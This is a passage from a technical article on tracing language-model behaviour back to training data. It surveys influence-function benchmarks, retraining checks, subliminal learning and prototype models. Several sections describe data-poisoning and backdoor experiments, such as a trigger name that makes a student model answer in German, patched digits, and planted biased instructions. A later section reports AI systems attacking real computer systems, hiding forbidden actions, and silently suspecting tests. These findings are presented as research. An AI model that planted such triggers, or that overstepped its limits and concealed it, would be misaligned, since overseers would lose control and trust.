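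Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise individual examples until their capacity is full. With more data, they store less about individual examples and rely more on general patterns. The researchers fitted a formula for how well someone can tell from a model's loss whether a text was in its training data, and checked it on models with up to 1.5 billion weights. For an average text, the formula predicts that this test will do no better than chance once training uses 100 or more tokens per weight. The 7-billion-weight model in this example was trained on about 570 tokens per weight.

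A model can complete a passage correctly without having memorised it. When Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on enough text without duplicates, the models completed passages from the training data about as often as passages outside it.

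## Testing whether a trace is correct

A model can complete a passage that it never trained on, so a matching text in the training data may have had nothing to do with the completion. Any trace raises the same doubt, because attribution methods return a ranked list whether or not the top examples had an effect. Researchers check such lists in four main ways, from weakest to strongest:

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
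|---|---|---|
| The top examples look relevant | The method returns related text | Whether that text changed the model |
| The method finds examples with a known effect | It can find a source in at least one controlled case | Whether it works on ordinary data, where many texts teach the same thing |
| Retraining without the examples changes the result | As a group, the examples mattered in this run | Which of them mattered, and whether other text could replace them |
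| The result repeats across random seeds | It comes from the data and not from one run's chance events | How one particular weight got its value |

A single weight can't pass the last check if the starting values change, because its position is arbitrary. A head or a feature can pass if researchers can recognise it in every run by what it does.

Most published tests measure an output, such as the loss on a sentence or the answer to a question. Many different sets of weights give the same output, so a method can predict outputs well and still be wrong about a weight. To test a trace of one weight directly, researchers would repeat the training run with the same starting values and data order but without the traced examples, then compare the weight's new value with the predicted one. For an attention head, they can measure how well it performs its function after retraining, as Chen, Luo and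 Pan did for induction heads.

### Splitting a corpus by rule or fact

Sindlinger and colleagues built a test in which they knew which sentences a method should return. They chose a property, such as containing a reflexive like "himself", and moved every sentence with that property into a separate set. They then trained one GPT-2-type model on all the text and another on the text without this set. If only the first model preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", they treated the set as the source of the preference and checked whether influence functions ranked its sentences highly.

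The researchers ranked sentences by how much more each one supported the correct version than the wrong one. The table shows the share of the top ten sentences that had the property, for the best of three influence methods.

| Property | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions, as in "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% |
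| Words that need a negation, such as "anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexives | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while plain gradient similarity was the weakest. For reflexives, however, the top ten results from BM25 were all correct. BM25 is a keyword search that scores texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. When a particular word marks the property, a text search can be more accurate than an influence function and use less compute.

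Many of the remaining sentences were relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but "his" refers back to "boy" as a reflexive would. For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, only 19% of K-FAC's top sentences from Wikipedia named both places, and 66% named just one. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think the way they scaled the scores favours very short texts. Other top sentences gave the capital of a different country or used the words "capital of" with neither name.

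The scores for facts are low partly because a sentence counted as a hit only if it named both places. For less common names, however, the researchers had also removed sentences that named just one, so their retraining can't show whether the model learns part of the fact from those sentences.

Facts were also harder to remove than grammar. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its training text supported. The model trained without the relevant sentences lacked only 261 of them, so it could apparently guess or infer the rest. Removing the text for one fact sometimes corrected another. For example, a model trained without sentences about Warsaw could stop choosing Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic and choose Prague instead. All these results come from a single seed.

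### Fifty documents for one fact

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided the problem of prior knowledge by inventing the facts. For their benchmark, CATT, they fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion weights on documents about made-up functions that always return the same value, or made-up rules for sorting objects into queues. The model can only have learned the answers from these documents. The test questions use a format that doesn't appear in the documents.

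If N documents state a fact, a method's score is the fraction of its N highest-ranked documents that state that fact. On the function task with 50 facts, as the number of documents per fact rose from one to fifty, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods never exceeded 0.35. When the researchers added documents that imitated the wording of the questions but described irrelevant functions, TRAK's score dropped almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name.

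Part of the problem lies in the usual loss for language models, cross-entropy, which is −log p for a token that the model gives probability p. Let z be the token's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which rises as the model becomes more confident. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to z is −(1 − p). If the loss is instead the negative log-odds, −z, the slope is always −1. The two gradients therefore point the same way but differ in size:

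gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

A token's gradient is half of its log-odds gradient at p = 0.5 and a hundredth of it at p = 0.99. After fine-tuning, the model is confident about the tokens that state the fact, so their gradients nearly vanish and less predictable words, such as the names of example objects, dominate the document's score. Repeating a fact in more documents probably makes this worse, because the model becomes more confident about it.

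Averaging adds to the problem. A document's gradient is the average over all its tokens, and only a few of them carry the fact. Yu and colleagues therefore switched to negative log-odds and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. For one model trained with fifty documents per fact and the imitation documents, simple gradient similarity improved as follows:

| Loss | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
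|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across six methods, and averaged over all versions of the benchmark, the two changes together raised the score by 35 to 72 percentage points.

The factor 1 − p is the same kind of error that moved the spam filter's weights. A token that the model now predicts confidently would hardly change the weights if training continued, but it may have changed them a lot when the model was first learning the fact. A record of the updates includes those earlier changes, which a gradient from the finished model does not include. Negative log-odds brings the token back into the ranking, but its gradient is not the step that training took, so we can't treat it as a contribution to a weight.

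A low score in this benchmark isn't always a wrong estimate either. If fifty documents state a fact, leaving out one may change almost nothing, just as leaving out one of ten identical e-mails hardly changed the spam filter. A method that correctly estimates counterfactual effects could therefore give all fifty a score near zero and fail the test.

Yu and colleagues therefore also retrained models on FTRACE-TREX, an existing set of real facts, after removing the highest-ranked documents. At the largest removal, factual accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with its log-odds ranking. Switching to the log-odds loss and keeping only the top tokens increased the drop from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for simple gradient similarity. Most of this gain came from the change of loss. Keeping only the top tokens changed the drop by at most six points, so that step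 may suit CATT's documents better than ordinary text.

### Removing indirect evidence for grammar

The partial matches that Sindlinger and colleagues found might be errors, or they might be text from which a model really learns. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested this by retraining. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in transformers with 67 million weights, trained on Wikipedia from five different sets of starting weights. For each phenomenon, they:

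1. used EK-FAC to score every training sentence by its effect on the model's preference for correct over incorrect sentences;
2. set aside the sentences that contained the phenomenon, using hand-written filters;
3. removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that were left, about 2.5% of the corpus;
4. retrained with the same starting weights and data order, and tested the model on new sentence pairs.

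The control was to remove random sentences of the same lengths and with similarly common words. Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than the control did for all 15 phenomena and all five sets of starting weights. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that shared the most words with the test pairs lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the effect.

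The removed sentences often contained part of the phenomenon's structure. One test sentence was "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves." The high-scoring text for this phenomenon included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive and its subject but no clause between them. Across the 11 phenomena that Dai and colleagues could compare, the removed sentences met the filters' structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the control's rate.

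Removing the high-scoring sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3, so these sentences weren't just generally useful text. Related phenomena also shared more of them, with an average overlap of 11.7% within a grammatical category and 5.8% between categories.

This is strong evidence that many sentences without a given construction help a model learn it. Exact instances of the construction made up a median of only 5.7% of the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences, so searching the training data for them would have missed most of the influential text. But the largest drops tended to occur where the models had barely learned the rule. For one type of question, they were right only 31% of the time even before the removal, which is worse than guessing. Some of those drops may reflect habits tied to the test's sentence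 templates. The filters may also have missed some direct examples, and Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand.

The experiment needed 270 training runs and about 5,700 GPU-hours, even for such small models. It changed the models' grammatical preferences, which are outputs, but it doesn't show which weights the sentences shaped.

### Rewriting examples instead of deleting them

Deleting influential examples sometimes has little effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this means that the method picked the wrong examples. They fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion weights and used EK-FAC to find examples that made a model more or less likely to decline unanswerable questions. They then deleted 2.5% of the training examples, counted them twice, or replaced their answers with ones that either declined or attempted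 the question.

Deleting examples or counting them twice had unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Rewriting them changed the models' behaviour in the intended direction, and more strongly than rewriting random examples. The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using OLMo2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. In the table, "top" examples are those predicted to strengthen refusal. The first two tests measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, and XSTest measures whether it answers harmless ones. Higher scores are better on all three.

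| Change to the training data | Harmful jailbreak prompts | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Top examples deleted | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| Top examples counted twice | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Top examples rewritten as refusals | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Random examples rewritten as refusals | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Top examples rewritten to comply | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
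| Random examples rewritten to comply | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

Counting the top examples twice should have strengthened refusal, but both scores for harmful requests fell slightly. Rewriting the same examples as refusals raised both scores, but the model then also refused many harmless requests. Rewriting examples so that the responses complied badly damaged refusal even when the examples were chosen at random, so the ranking added little on the jailbreak prompts, though it added much more on HarmBench.

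This result is useful to developers who want to change a model, but rewriting examples is a weaker check on a trace than deleting them, because a rewritten example teaches something the original didn't. The result shows that the ranking found examples where a different answer would affect the model's behaviour. It doesn't show that the original answers produced the behaviour, and deleting the examples gave little sign that they did.

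### Shuffled data and changing scores

Retraining can also mislead because two runs on identical data give different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the finished model as one random draw from the models a dataset could produce. It aims to predict how removing an example would change the distribution of those models.

A training example can change the distribution of a network's predictions across training runs without moving their average much. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction more than removing any other. Removing a neighbouring point had only a modest effect on the average but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A method that ranks points by their average effect would rank the second point too low. The LDS in its usual form has the same limit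 because it compares only average effects.

Chance differences between training runs easily hide the effect of a single example. Suppose the loss on a test sentence has a standard deviation of 1 between runs, and leaving out one document shifts its average by 0.01. Measuring that shift at twice its standard error would take about 80,000 runs with the document and 80,000 without it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this kind of noise can be why influence functions fail to predict a single retraining run. The estimated change in the distribution across runs may still be accurate.

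They also prove that, under certain conditions, an example's effect, followed step by step through a long enough training run, approaches the influence function's estimate plus an extra part that lies in the flat directions of the loss. This extra part depends on the history of the run and may never settle. In a test on predicting the strength of concrete, it hardly affected the network's outputs, and the step-by-step and influence-function estimates of an example's effect reached a correlation of about 0.9. But movement along a flat direction does change individual weights, so this agreement doesn't show that the influence function is right about any one of them.

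The random order of the training data also affects the scores. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a digit classifier twice, swapping only the positions of two images of the digit 1 between runs. Methods including TracIn and TRAK gave an image a high score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Some of that difference may be real, since B's contribution in the three-step run ranged from 0 to −0.375 depending on its position. But a score that depends on the order of the data does not reliably predict what will happen in a run with a different order.

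The average effect of removing a training example isn't enough to show which example matters more. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. Both have the same average effect. Someone who plans to retrain once would prefer to remove the first, but would prefer to remove the second if they were training many models and keeping the best.

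Panda and colleagues define influence by how easily one could tell from a measurement whether the example was in the training data. Let α be the rate at which a test wrongly concludes that the example was missing, and β the rate at which it fails to notice that it was. The score is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If both error rates are 50%, the test is guessing and μ is 0. If both are 16%, μ is about 2. In theory, this takes hundreds of training runs. Their method, f-INE, approximates it in one by comparing gradients from batches with and without the example at many points during training.

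One test of f-INE added 50 instructions with a negative slant on Joe Biden to a fine-tuning set for Llama-3.1-8B. The fifth of the data that f-INE ranked highest contained more than 60% of the planted instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. For one instruction, the average gradients with and without it were almost equal, but a few values were extreme. LESS scored it 0.04 and f-INE scored it 2.64.

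f-INE's scores also varied 64% less than LESS's across three seeds, relative to their average size. Stable scores can still be wrong, and f-INE never trains without the example. It did only about as well as TracIn on mislabelled digits.

For a single weight, one can retrain the model several times from the same starting values, shuffling the data each time, and see how the weight's final value is distributed. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues found that comparisons between kinds of data are more likely to hold across runs than lists of documents are.

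### Number lists that teach a preference

A person who checks whether the top examples look relevant assumes that the responsible data resembles the behaviour. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found cases where it doesn't and called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the set-up:

1. The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
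2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names cats.

A reader would see nothing about cats in any of the lists. The teacher's instruction slightly changes which numbers it tends to produce, and training the student to imitate those tendencies can also change its answers about animals. The effect is most reliable when both models come from the same original model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Schrodi and colleagues that traced the effect mostly to rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Excluding those positions from training largely stopped the transfer.

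*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much each token's probability depends on the teacher's trait by comparing the model's predictions with and without the trait. In lists from a teacher that loved owls, five tokens per sequence accounted for about 67% of the total difference. But this method requires knowing the trait in advance. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), so do several existing ways to prevent the trait from being transferred.

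*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) recovered the trait without knowing it beforehand. Its method, SALVE, keeps the original model's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find an instruction, made of numbers instead of words, that best helps the model predict the lists. SALVE then has the model put this instruction into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the wordings that help it predict the lists best. The resulting text named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while methods that searched directly for a text instruction never did.

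The number lists therefore contain a pattern that the model can use but a human reader can't see. Finding the pattern doesn't prove that it shaped a particular student, because Hu and colleagues also recovered traits from lists that had failed to pass them on. To show that the lists caused a trait, someone would have to train one student on them and another on lists from an ordinary teacher, then compare the two.

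The change to the weights can be simple even when the data is not. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a sum of a few outer products to each matrix and leaving the original weights unchanged. The number of outer products is the rank. At ranks below 64, the strongest outer product in each matrix was enough to produce most of the effect. Someone could therefore find the part of the weights that carries the preference without learning anything readable about the data behind it.

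The effect is also fragile. At LoRA rank 8, students whose training lists came with a system prompt about ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of their answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when tested with the default prompt of Qwen, the model they were copied from. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. At rank 256 with the matching prompt, the rate fell to 17.9%, and full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, produced no effect. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. Later experiments weaken that conclusion. In them, a different trait did pass to a student through full fine-tuning, although it later disappeared in most runs.

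### Examples that work only together

Those later experiments, in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), show that an example's effect can depend on the rest of the dataset. A teacher model that always answered in German wrote 5,000 number lists for prompts that mentioned a user called Michael. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other users. A new student trained on both sets gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael, and to none that didn't.

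Longer training doesn't explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. When the total was fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the lists poisoned, and it disappeared when none or all were. Similar results appeared with other kinds of data:

| Poisoned data | Behaviour measured | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
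|---|---|---|---|
| 600 requests from Michael, answered with outdated bird names | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a grading script, with a prompt that asks for this | Misaligned answers under the same prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, with a white patch and the label 7 | Other digits with the patch classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

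In the digit experiment, the clean images were correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of other digits lowered the rate to 6.2%. The effect is strongest when the clean data matches the poisoned data in everything except the trigger and the unwanted behaviour, but a close match isn't always necessary. In the experiment with cheating answers, a general instruction dataset still raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 9.7%.

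Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always occurs together with the number task, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the teacher's trait. Training favours small changes, and the task is a much larger feature of the input than one name, so the model links the trait to the task. Ordinary questions don't contain the task, and the trait stays hidden. Clean lists show the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The predicted strength of the trait on questions with the name is

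L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely their tasks match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean lists with q = 1 raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated text, with q = 0, leaves it at 0.03.

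The formula reproduces the shape of the results but doesn't cover every case. For example, Gemma-3-4B, a different student model, learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data. The experiments used small models and fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether the same thing happens in pretraining.

Such combinations make it impossible to divide credit neatly. Removing either the poisoned lists or the clean ones lowers the German rate from 72% to 0, because neither group has this effect without the other. The two counterfactual effects add up to 144 percentage points, twice the total. The spam filter's identical e-mails were the opposite case, since each could partly replace the other.

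Someone searching for the pattern behind a weight could therefore miss it. They would see only lists of numbers if they read the top examples, and the poisoned lists would seem harmless if tested alone. The pattern is in the difference between two groups, in which one name goes with slightly different numbers. To find it, they would have to compare the examples that pushed the weight up with similar ones that pushed it down, use the model itself to look for differences that people can't read, and retrain on each group alone and on both together.

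## Tracing in large language models today

Tracing a model with billions of weights requires a public training record. Pythia includes models with up to 12 billion weights, along with their training data in its original order and 154 checkpoints per model. OLMo 3 has versions with 7 and 32 billion weights, and the first Apertus release went up to 70 billion. SwaFlow's record is more detailed but covers only models with up to 3.7 billion weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish neither the training data nor the checkpoints of their leading models, so only their own staff could trace those models.

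Compute and storage remain the main limits on full records and metagradients, so the largest traces rely on influence estimates or other shortcuts. Software is a smaller obstacle, thanks to libraries such as Bergson and the one in *dattri-LLM*.

### The largest traces so far

Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, in 2023. They used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion weights to find which training texts made a given answer more likely. For some questions they narrowed the pool of texts with a keyword search, and for others they scored the texts against many questions in one pass through the data. With the largest models, the most influential texts often shared the question's theme but not its wording. But a text's influence dropped to almost nothing if it gave the two halves of a fact in the opposite order from the question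 and answer. Sindlinger and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the scores follow surface features more than meaning.

In 2025, Chang and colleagues described TrackStar, which avoids narrowing the pool of texts first. They compressed the gradients of an 8-billion-weight model enough to search its whole training set of 160 billion tokens. The keyword search BM25 was still better at finding texts that state a given fact. But when they gave the model one extra training step on each method's top texts, TrackStar's texts raised the probability of the right answer more than BM25's did, so apparently the clearest statement of a fact is not always the text that would change the model most.

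Ruis and colleagues, also in 2025, applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion weights, using a sample of 5 million documents. Documents that support a fact reached the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. For arithmetic questions, the top documents rarely contained the answer and more often showed how to do that kind of calculation, for instance with a formula or code.

As in the tests on smaller models, a missing document doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues point to retraining experiments in which models recalled some facts whose two halves never appeared together in any training text. The experimenters think the models guessed typical answers or drew on related facts.

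In 2026, Chen and colleagues applied mechanistic data attribution to attention heads in OLMo-2-7B. *STRIDE* (2026) studied smaller models but tested its estimates more directly. It trained models with up to 1.38 billion weights on up to 18.2 billion tokens and compared the predicted effects of 256 subsets of the data with their actual effects. For the largest model, TracIn had an LDS of 0.11 and a method that compares activations had 0.07, both close to chance. STRIDE outperformed all the earlier methods in the comparison and was more than ten times faster than the best of them.

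| Trace | Largest model (weights) | Data searched | What it explains | How it limits compute | Check by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, 2023 | 52 billion | Part of the training set | An answer | Keyword filter, shared passes | None at this size |
| Chang and colleagues, 2025 | 8 billion | 160 billion tokens | A factual answer | Compressed gradients | One extra step on the top texts |
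| Ruis and colleagues, 2025 | 35 billion | 5 million documents | An answer | Sample of the data | None at this size |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 7 billion | A stretch of pretraining | An attention head | One head's weights, 384 GPU-hours | None at this size |
| *STRIDE*, 2026 | 1.38 billion | 18.2 billion tokens | Loss on test texts | Infers single effects from subsets | 256 subsets |

Only one of these traces concerns a part of the network. Chen and colleagues confirmed this kind of trace by retraining models with at most 160 million weights, less than a fortieth the size of OLMo-2-7B.

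Published results give reason to doubt that the larger traces would all pass. Luo and colleagues cite several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. They also describe Infusion, which uses influence functions to choose small changes to existing training examples that would plant a behaviour. It worked reliably only on image models, and in language models the effect faded with longer training.

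### Text search and learned rankings

Ai2's OLMoTrace searches an OLMo model's full training data, which contains trillions of tokens, in a few seconds. It uses an index of the data, not gradients or weights, to find every stretch of the model's answer that appears word for word in a training document. It keeps the longest and least common stretches, retrieves documents that contain them, and ranks those documents by how many words they share with the whole conversation.

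This search is fast, but it gives no evidence about cause. OLMoTrace misses paraphrases, and its developers warn that a matching document may not have affected the answer. To study a node, someone could search the same kind of index for the phrases that activate it most strongly. The results would show how often those phrases occur and in what kinds of text, which would help them decide where to look next.

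*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) computes gradients for a sample of texts with a large model, then trains a much smaller network to place two texts close together if their gradients point in similar directions. Each further text needs only one pass through the small network. This network, which has 68 million weights, ranked texts for Qwen3-4B 35 times faster than a method that computes compressed gradients from Qwen3-4B itself. After learning from 300 samples, it reproduced the larger model's rankings better than gradients from smaller models of the same family did.

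One test on Pythia-1B involved finding 66 toxic examples among 10,000. The scores below are average precision, which is 1 if all the toxic examples are ranked first.

| Method | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.29 | not given |
| Influcoder | 0.65 | 2 minutes, plus 4 for set-up |
| LESS, which compares gradients | 0.66 | 80 minutes |

Influcoder performs much worse on kinds of text that were not in its sample. It is also trained to imitate gradient similarity, so it learns that method's mistakes. Kachler and colleagues mention an alternative, AirRep, which learns from the results of thousands of small training runs. Its scores are therefore based on measured effects, but the runs require additional compute.

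### When the model writes its own training data

After pretraining, developers often train a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The updates still add up to the total change in each weight, so a developer who kept the answers could calculate each answer's recorded contribution. Counterfactual effects are harder to define because, without the update from one answer, the model would have written different answers later, and those would have produced different updates.

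*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the question. In both, we remove one answer's update. In a replay, we keep all the later answers from the actual run, while in what Rege calls an intervention, we let the changed model write new ones.

The two can even differ on whether an answer helped or hurt. Suppose a model chooses between answers A and B, and both always earn a reward of 1. It starts with a 50% chance of each, so the log-odds of A are 0. After each choice, training changes the log-odds by 1 divided by the probability of the chosen answer, up for A and down for B. This is the learning rule from Rege's example, with a learning rate of 1.

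The model first chooses A. A's log-odds rise by 2, which gives it a probability of 88%. The model then happens to choose B, which had a probability of 12%. A's log-odds fall by 8.4, and its probability ends at 0.2%.

| | Final probability of A with the first update | Without it | Effect of the first update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay: the second answer is still B | 0.2% | 12% | −12 points |
| Intervention: average over new second answers | 84% | 50% | +34 points |

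If the model chooses its second answer afresh, the first update usually leads to another A. The update seems to harm A in the replay because the replay follows an unlikely sequence, in which the update made B rare and so made the step after B very large.

Rege proves that replays cannot, in general, determine the effect of an intervention, even if researchers have a replay for every possible sequence of later answers and know each sequence's original probability. But if the model affects later data only through choices with known probabilities, researchers can reweight the recorded data to match what the changed model would have done. This works only if everything the changed model might do had some chance of happening in the original run.

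Reinforcement learning with fixed prompts and a fixed grader seems to fit this exception, because a language model assigns a probability to each answer it writes. But in practice the correction would probably be very noisy. It multiplies probability ratios over thousands of long answers, so a few recorded sequences could dominate the estimate.

A more modest option is to score answers only for the next update. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) does this for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that collects a set of answers before updating the model. Each answer's score is the dot product of its gradient and the average gradient on solutions that people prefer. Answers with a negative score push the model away from those solutions, so the method drops them and weights the rest by their scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics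 problems, exact-match accuracy was 6 to 13 percentage points higher than with ordinary PPO in all five models tested.

This is good evidence that the scores help choose training data. But each score covers only one moment and leaves out how an answer changes what the model writes later. Adding up the scores over a run would give something like a replay, which would also leave out this effect.

### Models built for tracing

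Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, change the model itself to make tracing easier. An ordinary transformer multiplies its final list of activations, z, by an output matrix W to get a score for each possible next token. Their model, PRISM, first compares z with thousands of learned directions called prototypes and keeps the best matches. The scores are then

token scores = Wr + Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ)

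where pᵢ is a prototype, aᵢ is how well it matches z, and r is the part of z that the chosen prototypes don't account for. Each prototype therefore adds a fixed pattern of token scores, scaled by the match. During training, two extra penalties pull each prototype towards activations from real text and pull those activations towards a prototype. This gives every prototype a neighbourhood of similar training passages.

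After the words "it can be fixed with a little" in a story, one prototype favoured "bit" as the next word, another favoured practical words such as "help" and "work", and a third favoured "love" and "kindness". The training passages nearest to the third prototype were about care, effort and creativity.

The structure also lets influence be estimated with less computation. A training token affects only the few prototypes it activates, so a short record of each token can replace its full gradient. The penalties reduce the interaction between prototypes as well. When prototypes interact strongly, small errors in the estimated curvature can become large errors in its inverse. The condition number of the interaction matrix, which measures this risk, fell from about 62 million without the penalties to 456 with the strongest ones.

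On a model with 124 million weights, scoring from the short records was 470 times faster than EK-FAC. It kept about 80% of the training sequences that a full calculation over the prototypes placed in the top 5%. Its rankings overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's, though EK-FAC is itself an estimate.

How PRISM's performance compares with an ordinary model's depends on the training data. With 1.6 billion weights and 10 billion tokens of educational web text, PRISM averaged 48.95% on seven standard tests, compared with 48.89% for an ordinary model. That version of PRISM used a later, improved configuration, and smaller versions were 1.3 to 2.1 points behind ordinary models. On Nemotron, another text collection, PRISM scored 47.3% after 10 billion tokens, while the ordinary model scored 49.7%, and PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to catch up. The prototypes add only 1.7% to the number of weights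 at this size and slow training by about 3%.

PRISM's prototypes are at the end of the network, and the layers below are an ordinary transformer. The prototypes can link a prediction to similar training passages, but they don't explain how a node in a middle layer formed. Adding prototypes to a finished model also works less well than training them with the model from the start. On a scale where 1 means that the prototypes closely match real activations, those added later reached at most 0.47, while those trained from the start reached 0.99.

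### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic has the training data, checkpoints and compute that most outsiders lack, but its interpretability team has moved away from explaining whole networks. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main goal used to be to explain a model's mechanisms fully in terms of readable parts. This has proved difficult, and the team now prefers work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team reported a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

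The Anthropic team's new priorities include finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey says investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time and what in the context drove its decision. Those questions concern the model's activations in one situation, and answering them does not require knowing which training data made the model behave that way.

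Translating activations into text has been more successful than the full accounts. Anthropic uses such tools in monitors for its deployed models, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, which uses two copies of the language model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second predicts the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate prediction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

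In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. In another test, automated auditors using this tool could successfully investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, without seeing its training data.

A description of this kind explains what an activation represents on a given input, but not which training data produced it. For example, an activation might be described as the model's suspicion that it is being tested. To find out which texts led to that suspicion, researchers would still have to search the training data for candidate texts and retrain the model without them.

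### A suspicious node in a 7-billion-weight model

Suppose an auditor finds an MLP node in OLMo 3 7B that is strongly active whenever a user mentions a certain investment fund. The model also tends to recommend the fund. The auditor wants to know whether the node causes the recommendations and, if so, which training data is responsible.

The first job is to find out what the node does. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons are understandable even in models with up to trillions of weights, and that researchers misread early evidence for superposition. If so, looking directly at the node will often be enough. But this is an informal essay that offers a working hypothesis, and the BERT neuron with three apparent meanings is a reason to test any first impression. A sensible order of work would be:

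1. *Switch the node off.* The auditor measures how often the model recommends the fund with and without the node, and does the same for a few random nodes in the same layer. If the node makes no difference, there is no reason to trace it.
2. *List the texts that activate it.* These should come from several parts of the training data, and include moderate activations as well as the highest.
3. *Find out when it formed.* The node keeps its position during a training run, so the auditor can feed the same texts to each checkpoint. If the response appears only during fine-tuning, the search can skip the pretraining data.
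4. *Search for the fund's name.* A text index shows how often it occurs in the stretch of training where the response appeared, and whether the texts praise the fund.
5. *Score the examples from that stretch.* The measured quantity is the node's activation on questions about the fund, minus its activation on similar questions about other funds. This can find influential texts that don't name the fund.
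6. *Retrain.* Starting from the checkpoint before the response appeared, the auditor repeats the stretch without the suspected texts, and again without the same amount of random text.

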